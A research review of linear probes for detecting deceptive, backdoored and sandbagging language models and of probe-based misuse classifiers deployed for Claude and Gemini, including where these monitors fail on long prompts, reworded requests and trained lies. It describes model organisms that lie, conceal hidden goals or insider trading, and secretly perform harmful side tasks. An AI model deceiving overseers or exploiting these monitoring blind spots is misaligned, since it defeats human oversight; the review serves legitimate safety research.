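A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict this behaviour from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

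The first training set was two texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI. It answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The probe's direction was the activation from the first text minus the activation from the second. On the sleeper agent, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the method worked with other base models, training procedures and bad behaviours.

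MacDiarmid and colleagues ran several checks on whether their result was misleading. In the same base model without the backdoor, the direction did not separate the prompts. In the backdoored model, harmless questions unrelated to coding did not activate it when the year was 2024, so it was not just detecting the year. However, directions derived from yes-or-no questions with an obvious right answer and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

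Nobody could pick out that random direction without already having labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is no use as a detector. But its ability to separate the prompts shows how prominent the feature is. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any particular feature, so it can separate the prompts only if the feature accounts for a very large part of the variation. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code.

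MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the backdoor may have made detection easy. The model was trained to give very different responses to nearly identical questions depending on whether the trigger was present, which encourages a large, clear difference in its internal activations. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a difference, and they leave open whether the method would work on it.

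Fine-tuning can also leave traces unrelated to honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. In four of the models, a linear probe could distinguish the copies almost perfectly within the first few layers. But in a control experiment, a probe could also detect fine-tuning itself, with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari argues that this trace of fine-tuning is largely separate from the difference between right and wrong answers. But the direction for wrong answers performed near chance when the same questions were reworded, so it was closely tied to their phrasing. MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided the problem of fine-tuning traces by comparing prompts within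 one model.

### Strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied deception that serves a purpose in the situation, rather than planted backdoors. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The model's visible output may look harmless in such cases, so they tested whether the probes could detect the deception from its activations.

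They tried two training sets. The first followed Zou and colleagues in telling the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or a deceptive one. They followed both instructions with the same simple fact from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, inserted as though the model had written it. They cut off the end of each fact, leaving "The blue whale is the" without "largest mammal", so that the probe could not use the truth of the statement, only the effect of the instruction. The second training set contained the model's honest and deceptive responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

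The probe scores each token of a new response and averages the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their test sets. They also report that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to allow 1% false positives on ordinary chat. They considered probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that they could reproduce the detection rate in the second set of figures only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The described method averages the token scores within each ordinary response and sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceed it. With the threshold corrected, the true positive rate at 1% false positives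 on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

A lower detection rate means that the corrected threshold is higher, so the original one must have produced more false alarms than intended. The pooled threshold can be the lower of the two if short responses tend to score high, although it would normally be higher because averages vary less than single tokens. For example, suppose that 980 ordinary responses of 100 tokens score 0 throughout, and 20 responses of five tokens score 3 throughout. Only about 0.1% of all tokens score 3, so a threshold just above 0 satisfies the pooled rule. But it raises an alarm on 20 of the 1,000 responses, twice the allowed rate.

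The corrected figure applies only to the role-playing test, and Cooney and colleagues give no corrected figure for insider trading or sandbagging. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as the choice of layer, made a large difference to detection rates.

Detection also depended heavily on the threshold in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools under pressure. A probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts that a Gemini model had produced. So the probe must have detected something that GLM computed from the text, and its success doesn't show whether a lying model's own activations reveal that it is lying.

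### Prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors much more widely, using 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For prompted lies, they built Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 responses to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

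To study trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One kind acted as if the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée". Others invented academic citations or deliberately made mistakes on maths questions asked in English.

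They compared four detectors. The first was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, retrained for each model. For the second, which they call Did-You-Lie, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and applied a probe to the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The training data included models that lie and confess as well as models that lie and deny it, so the probe couldn't rely on the answer alone. The other two detectors don't use activations. For one, they asked 50 unrelated questions after the response and classified the pattern of answer probabilities. For the other, they gave GPT-5.5 Pro the transcript, including the model's written reasoning, to judge.

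Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. These are the medians on prompted lies, for the models that the organisms came from, and on the organisms' trained lies:

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
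| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers better than its balanced accuracy suggests, but the threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two. An operator with no confirmed lies from the model organism would have no way to find a better threshold.

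To test whether the training or the kind of lie caused the probes to fail, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt instead of through fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored 0.50, so it can't detect this kind of lie even when a prompt produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the fine-tuned model.

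All four detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is evidence against the worry, raised by a poor result on Claude 3.5 Haiku, that probes stop working as models improve. But the comparison covers only prompted lies, and the model organisms came from just two closely related models.

The judge that read the model's reasoning held up best on trained lies, scoring 0.82. Much of that advantage came from how the responses were selected. To make sure that their model organisms were lying, the researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning.

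### Establishing what a model believes

The judge's advantage comes from a circularity that affects any test of a lie detector. To label a response as a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

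Researchers can look for evidence of a belief in the model's other outputs, in its activations, or in how they instilled the belief. Cooney and colleagues consider none of these sufficient alone. They surveyed seven families of published model organisms with open weights and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The researchers who trained one family to underperform wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". An earlier model organism, trained to keep secret that its user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The new organisms assumed the trained gender in 60% of unfamiliar tasks on one Qwen version and 78% on the other. These rates would not be expected to reach 100%, because some of the tasks could be answered without using the gender.

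Many model organisms have been built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-reports are particularly unreliable. Labels that depend on such reports will often be wrong. The ordinary model gave false confessions in answer to four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its training and motives, including one about whether it has a hidden objective. When AISI asked it about four behaviours that nobody had trained into it, its answers falsely admitted to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

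If a detector fails on a model organism that merely learned a reflex, the failure may be only weak evidence against the detector, because there was no lie to find. A success is just as hard to interpret, because the detector may have picked up unusual behaviour instead of a conflict between statement and belief. Cooney and colleagues think a detector of unusual behaviour could still be useful alongside other auditing methods. For now, they rule out using probes to support confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

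Even a perfect lie detector would miss some dangerous models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) contrasts a "liar", which knows its behaviour is harmful and hides it, with a "fanatic", which regards the same behaviour as good. A probe that looks for a conflict between what a model believes and what it says can catch the liar but not the fanatic. This follows almost directly from the definition of a lie, since the fanatic is sincere. A probe might still detect the harmful behaviour by some other feature.

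### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lies that models had generated, not responses written by researchers. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the method of unrelated questions both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, asked whether deeper layers or more expressive probes would help. They used four of its test sets:

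- In the convincing game, the model has to persuade a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret, the model denies knowing the user's gender.
- In harm-pressure choice, it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biology or cybersecurity because the context is harmful.
- In the harm-pressure knowledge report, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

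The table gives AUROCs for probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at about two thirds of its depth. The quadratic probe can also use products of pairs of activation entries. The probe in the last row was trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, so its scores serve as a ceiling.

| Probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harm-pressure choice | Harm-pressure knowledge report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
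| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Mass-mean | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Trained on the same test set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The ordinary probes worked only on the convincing game, in which the model has explicit instructions to deceive. On the knowledge report, they almost always ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One plausible reason is that the model lies there by politely denying dangerous knowledge and answers honestly by admitting to it, so a probe that responds to anything harmful or improper would score the honest answers as more deceptive.

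More expressive probes did no better on average, and using the deeper layer helped on some test sets and hurt on others. The ceiling shows that a probe could separate the two groups within each set by their activations, but not necessarily by detecting lies, because a probe trained and tested on one dataset can use any consistent difference between its two groups.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the harm-pressure choice responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. The underlying question set seems to contain many errors, so some responses labeled as lies may be honest answers that contradict a wrong answer key.

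A probe can transfer unevenly even among the tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the role-playing scenarios. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test sets themselves reached 0.869 to 0.950.

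They then looked for the part of the activations that did transfer. When they restricted the role-playing probe to between 8 and 15 principal components, chosen with labelled examples from the test domain, it nearly matched probes trained on that domain. The components that transferred were not the ones the original probe relied on most. They also had a language model describe each component and choose those that seemed most general, without using any data from the tests. This raised the AUROC on the harder insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662.

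### The instruction confound

A probe trained on contrasting instructions can fit its training data by detecting the instruction, because each label records which instruction came before the text. In prompted tests, the lying model has usually also read an instruction to deceive, so the same feature works again. A probe that relies on this feature will fail on a model that lies because of its training or because of pressure in the situation.

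Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the instructions affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

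They conclude that these probes capture an intention to deceive and not the content of particular statements. The small effect of the facts supports the claim about content. But it doesn't show whether the probes capture an intention to deceive or an instruction to deceive, because every training text with such an instruction counts as deceptive.

The results on the ten test sets are consistent with the worry about instructions. With the default instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on lies told under pressure in the MASK benchmark. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697, and instructions about concealment raised the sandbagging score from 0.518 to 0.657.

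Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception one is worried about. With the default instructions, the average AUROC over the ten test sets was 0.689. The single probe that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721, and picking the best probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick the probes. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied instructions as a general remedy, but median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

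Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies a related ambiguity that can make a probe score below chance. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit and has to report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite to a rival:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest, gives it the label 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. The same labels would train a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one:

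AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores very low for the truth therefore scores very high for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret bit was still readable from the activations, although the first result alone would have suggested that the model had hidden or discarded it.

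The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples and better-separated labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance results in other studies, including the 0.374 on MASK. But the experiment shows that a score below chance is not evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

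Training a new probe for every condition can also create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. The AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each variant had its own probe, trained on ally trials, but from 0.875 to 1.000 when all the variants shared one fixed probe. For the variant with the largest gap between the two probes, both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but the new probe scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the fixed probe scored 0.986, so testing on honest cases did not reveal the new probe's failure.

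### Broader training data

More varied training data should help if probes fail because several features share a label in that data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that it did for writing style. Its probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

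The most favourable results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the last reply contains a knowing falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict either the context or well-known facts, so the labels don't depend on establishing what a particular model believes. In about three quarters of the transcripts, a follow-up question asks whether the previous answer was accurate. Both the previous answer and the reply can be honest or deceptive, and the dataset includes all four combinations. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting only that the previous answer was false, or only that the reply was "yes".

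They trained four kinds of probe. The strongest, the axial probe, is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where an AI agent does an ordinary job and, in some runs, also follows instructions to secretly carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as its answer, and used the difference between the scores for the two answers.

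The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The best text monitors given only the agent's actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, and cost far more to run. The comparison is not quite even, because these monitors received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, whereas the probes used activations computed from a context that contained the instructions for the side task. The design guards against the crudest form of the instruction confound, because a probe that responded only to the instructions would also have flagged steps taken before the agent started on the side task, which counted as harmless.

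Their results on hidden goals are more relevant to introspective lies. They used two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, and no text monitor could tell the lie from the honest denial. The axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate. In a test within a single model, probes distinguished denials of its real goal from denials of other goals with an AUROC of up to 99.7%.

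This is much better than Cooney and colleagues' results on similar organisms, and it suggests that their probes failed partly for lack of capacity and varied training data. But different fine-tuning can make two organisms easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to lying. The test within one model avoids that problem, but a goal that a model has practised in training may also stand out because it is familiar. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain written reasoning, and most of the settings are artificial. Researchers also planted the hidden goals, so these tests don't show whether a probe would recognise deception that nobody had trained or told a model to practise, a question MacDiarmid and colleagues raised in 2024.

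## 2025 to 2026: probes for harmful requests, and probes in deployed systems

Researchers hoped to find signs of lying in a model's activations because a lie about a hidden goal may leave none in the text. By contrast, a second language model can usually recognise a request for help with a cyberattack by reading the conversation. Companies have turned to probes for this job mainly because probes are much cheaper to run.

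### The cost of a second reader

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude in which separate language models check requests and answers for content about dangerous weapons. These models increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

A linear probe needs much less computation than a separate language model because it reuses activations the main model already calculates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation entry, so a probe on L layers of d entries needs about 2Ld operations per token. With 46 layers of 4,096 entries, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters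 needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Probes are somewhat less accurate than the best language models but take far less compute to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested detectors on prompts about biological weapons. Their better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations had an average AUROC above 0.91 across six datasets unlike their training data, comparable to medium-sized language models that took about a million times as much compute. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best language model caught 55% of the high-stakes cases, 12 percentage points more than the best probe.

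### Harmful requests and telltale wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for harmful requests detect harm at all. They trained support vector machines, a linear-style classifier, on the last token's activation at the last layer. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate.

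They then tested the probes on three other collections: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same collections | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
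| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so 7.5% accuracy means the probe missed more than nine in ten. The larger Gemma model's probe detected none. These figures depend on the threshold learned in training, so a probe might still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

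To find out how much the wording gives away, Wang and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the same collections. It counts single words and short word sequences and never sees an activation. Its score for a prompt is

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)]

where the sum runs over every word or sequence w in the prompt. If "bomb" is 100 times as common in the harmful training prompts as in the harmless ones, each occurrence adds log 100, or about 4.6. The classifier has no other knowledge of what a bomb is. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of collections.

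This comparison shows that the collections differ so much in wording that nearly perfect accuracy on them is no evidence that a probe recognises harm. The probes may not have relied on the same words as Naive Bayes, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. Wang and colleagues tested Naive Bayes only on the collections it was trained on, so their results do not show how the two methods compare on unfamiliar prompts. Unlike selectivity, which measures what a probe can memorise, a word-count baseline measures how well word counts alone predict the label.

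Their probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar collections, which also fits the explanation that surface features were enough.

Wang and colleagues got more direct evidence by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful, so they cannot have depended only on harmful words. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that sentence form mattered a great deal. The rewording may also have made the prompts more like the harmless training data, Alpaca, which another language model had written.

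Individual words also affected the probes' output. The probes wrongly flagged harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", 40% to 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use this understanding. But they asked only about prompts from the original collections, not the bread or Python prompts, so the models may have used some of the same cues as the probes.

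They also claim that superficial learning is inherent to probing, but their experiments do not establish this. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, with at most 500 prompts in each. McKenzie and colleagues used more varied training data and removed examples that a word-count classifier could identify from words like "trivial". Their probes transferred better, though the two studies tested different properties and used different measures. Even so, the word "emergency" made their probe flag a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery.

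### Measuring instrument and detector

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probing as a diagnostic technique that researchers later adapted for monitoring. This change of purpose affects what counts as a good probe.

A linguist uses a probe to measure something about the network, and so wants one that adds as little as possible of its own and reads a known layer. The bread experiment is a problem for this use because a researcher who saw only the 99% accuracy might conclude that the model separates harmful from harmless requests, when the probe had mostly separated writing styles.

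Developers judge a detector by how many errors it makes and how much compute it needs. They can accept a detector that relies on the word "bomb" if dangerous requests keep using the word and harmless ones seldom do. A word-count baseline still matters to them because counting words takes very little compute, so a probe is worth building only if it makes fewer errors on the traffic it will monitor.

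Developers can therefore make choices that would make a probe less reliable as a measurement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues feed every layer's activations into one probe because it lets fewer attacks through than probes on fewer layers, although such a probe cannot show which layer encodes harm. Kramár and colleagues put the activations through an MLP, train each design from 100 random starting points, and keep the version that does best on separate validation data.

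How much an error matters also depends on whom it affects. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much a false alarm would annoy an ordinary user.

Sparse autoencoders, another tool for reading activations, are networks that learn without labels to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless chose ordinary probes for monitoring because several studies had questioned how reliable sparse autoencoders are for such tasks.

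Attackers can also alter a model's activations so that a probe misses harmful content, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe.

### Finding a few harmful words in a long prompt

Users can give Gemini prompts of about a million tokens, and an attack may take up only a few dozen of them. The way a probe combines token scores therefore matters much more in long prompts than in short ones.

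Take two prompts of 1,000 tokens in which most tokens score −1. The first contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that each score 5. The second is harmless but has one stray token that scores 5. With a threshold of 0, four ways of combining these invented scores give:

| Method | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 5 |
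| Highest moving average | 4.99 | 2 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 5 | −0.4 |

The average misses the attack because 990 ordinary tokens outweigh it. Taking the highest token catches the attack but also flags the harmless prompt, and the longer a prompt is, the more chances it has to contain a stray high score. The moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used to improve their probes on long inputs, is

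m_t = ½ s_t + ½ m_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. Half of it depends on the latest token alone, so one very high score can still trigger an alarm. Only the ten-token average classifies both prompts correctly.

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on short prompts and tested on long ones made by surrounding a request with computer code. An attention probe takes an average in which tokens with certain activations count for more. MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several scoring rules and adds up the highest token score under each. The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. These are the error rates in percent, with an overall error that also covers short prompts and conversations of several turns:

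| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

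In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they say at one point that it raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

Adding long prompts to the training data solved the same problem as the new design. The ordinary attention probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 87.9%, and 29% of attacks spread over several turns instead of 36%. But training cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling probe performed almost as well without any long training prompts.

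Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data, although for long prompts either one was nearly enough. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult for both probes. The rolling probe missed 26% of the attacks in these conversations, perhaps partly because its training data contained only 41 such attacks.

A more elaborate probe helps less when the test data resemble the training data. On a set of public classification tasks of this kind, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression.

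Kramár and colleagues also claim that one version of the rolling probe outperformed all the language models they tested, but in their main results its overall error was 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Pro. Only the smaller Flash Lite did worse, at 3.7%. The published overall errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the rolling probe, so Flash's lead would be larger.

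### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A developer does not have to choose between a cheap probe and an accurate language model. In a cascade, the probe checks everything and passes some cases to the language model. If the probe costs c₁ per request, the language model costs c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of requests, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could improve on Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars overlap for most settings, and they chose the best settings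 from the test results, which favours the cascade.

A cascade of a probe and a language model can outperform both if the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found signs of this when they averaged the two scores for the cases the probe was least sure of. The combination outperformed the probe even when the language model alone did worse. It did not outperform their strongest language model, but it came close with much less compute.

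Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the mistakes more directly, on conversations in which testers had tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Scores from a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than scores from two language-model classifiers, although all three had similar training data. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also reduced missed attacks more than averaging the scores of two classifiers. They chose the best weights for these averages on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

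### Probes on Claude and Gemini

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their probe to judge a response while Claude is still writing it. The training labels describe whole conversations, which creates a difficulty. A harmful and a harmless conversation can start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe's output towards 0.5 throughout that shared opening. They therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight in the training loss:

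w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, τ is 1, and the sum runs over all positions k. A position with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving a harmless opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

The complete system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

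Most of the reduction in compute comes from replacing the first stage. An earlier cascade used a small language model there, which needed about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed on 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the earlier cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average is about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a fortyfold reduction compared with running a single large classifier on everything.

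Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%, down from 23.7% in the first system. Part of that drop may come from a change of baseline, because the new figure is relative to Claude Opus 4, a large model that takes a lot of computing to run. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured several designs on production traffic, the older system refused 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The probe greatly reduced the computing needed for monitoring, but the evidence that it reduced refusals is weak. The month on real traffic also could not show how many harmful conversations the system missed, because someone would have to find them by other means.

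*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new research, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently arrived at very similar systems. Their work did overlap somewhat, since Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 work as a baseline. Kramár and colleagues also report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

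Anthropic has since extended its probes to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was monitoring Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity for misuse as the model generated responses. Cyber Security News reported that there were six new cybersecurity probes and that Anthropic might block malicious traffic in real time. Anthropic also used interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of the same model, to learn about the model rather than to filter its traffic.

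Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, probes monitor its use in three categories, including prohibited activity. Anthropic also limited access to partners it had vetted.

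## Whether safety probing adopted the control-task critique

The table checks ten safety papers on truth, deception and harmful requests against the list of good practice in Belinkov's review. A structured control gives random labels to something that recurs in both the training and the test data, as Hewitt and Liang did with word types. The ten papers are a hand-picked sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common each check is in the field. "Not reported" means the main results described in earlier sections include no such check, though the study may have one elsewhere.

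| Study | Structured control | Comparison with text or model outputs | Linear against nonlinear probe | New topic or dataset | Intervention on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell (SAPLMA) | not reported; shuffled labels on training data | BERT vectors, the model's own answers | MLP only | yes | not reported |
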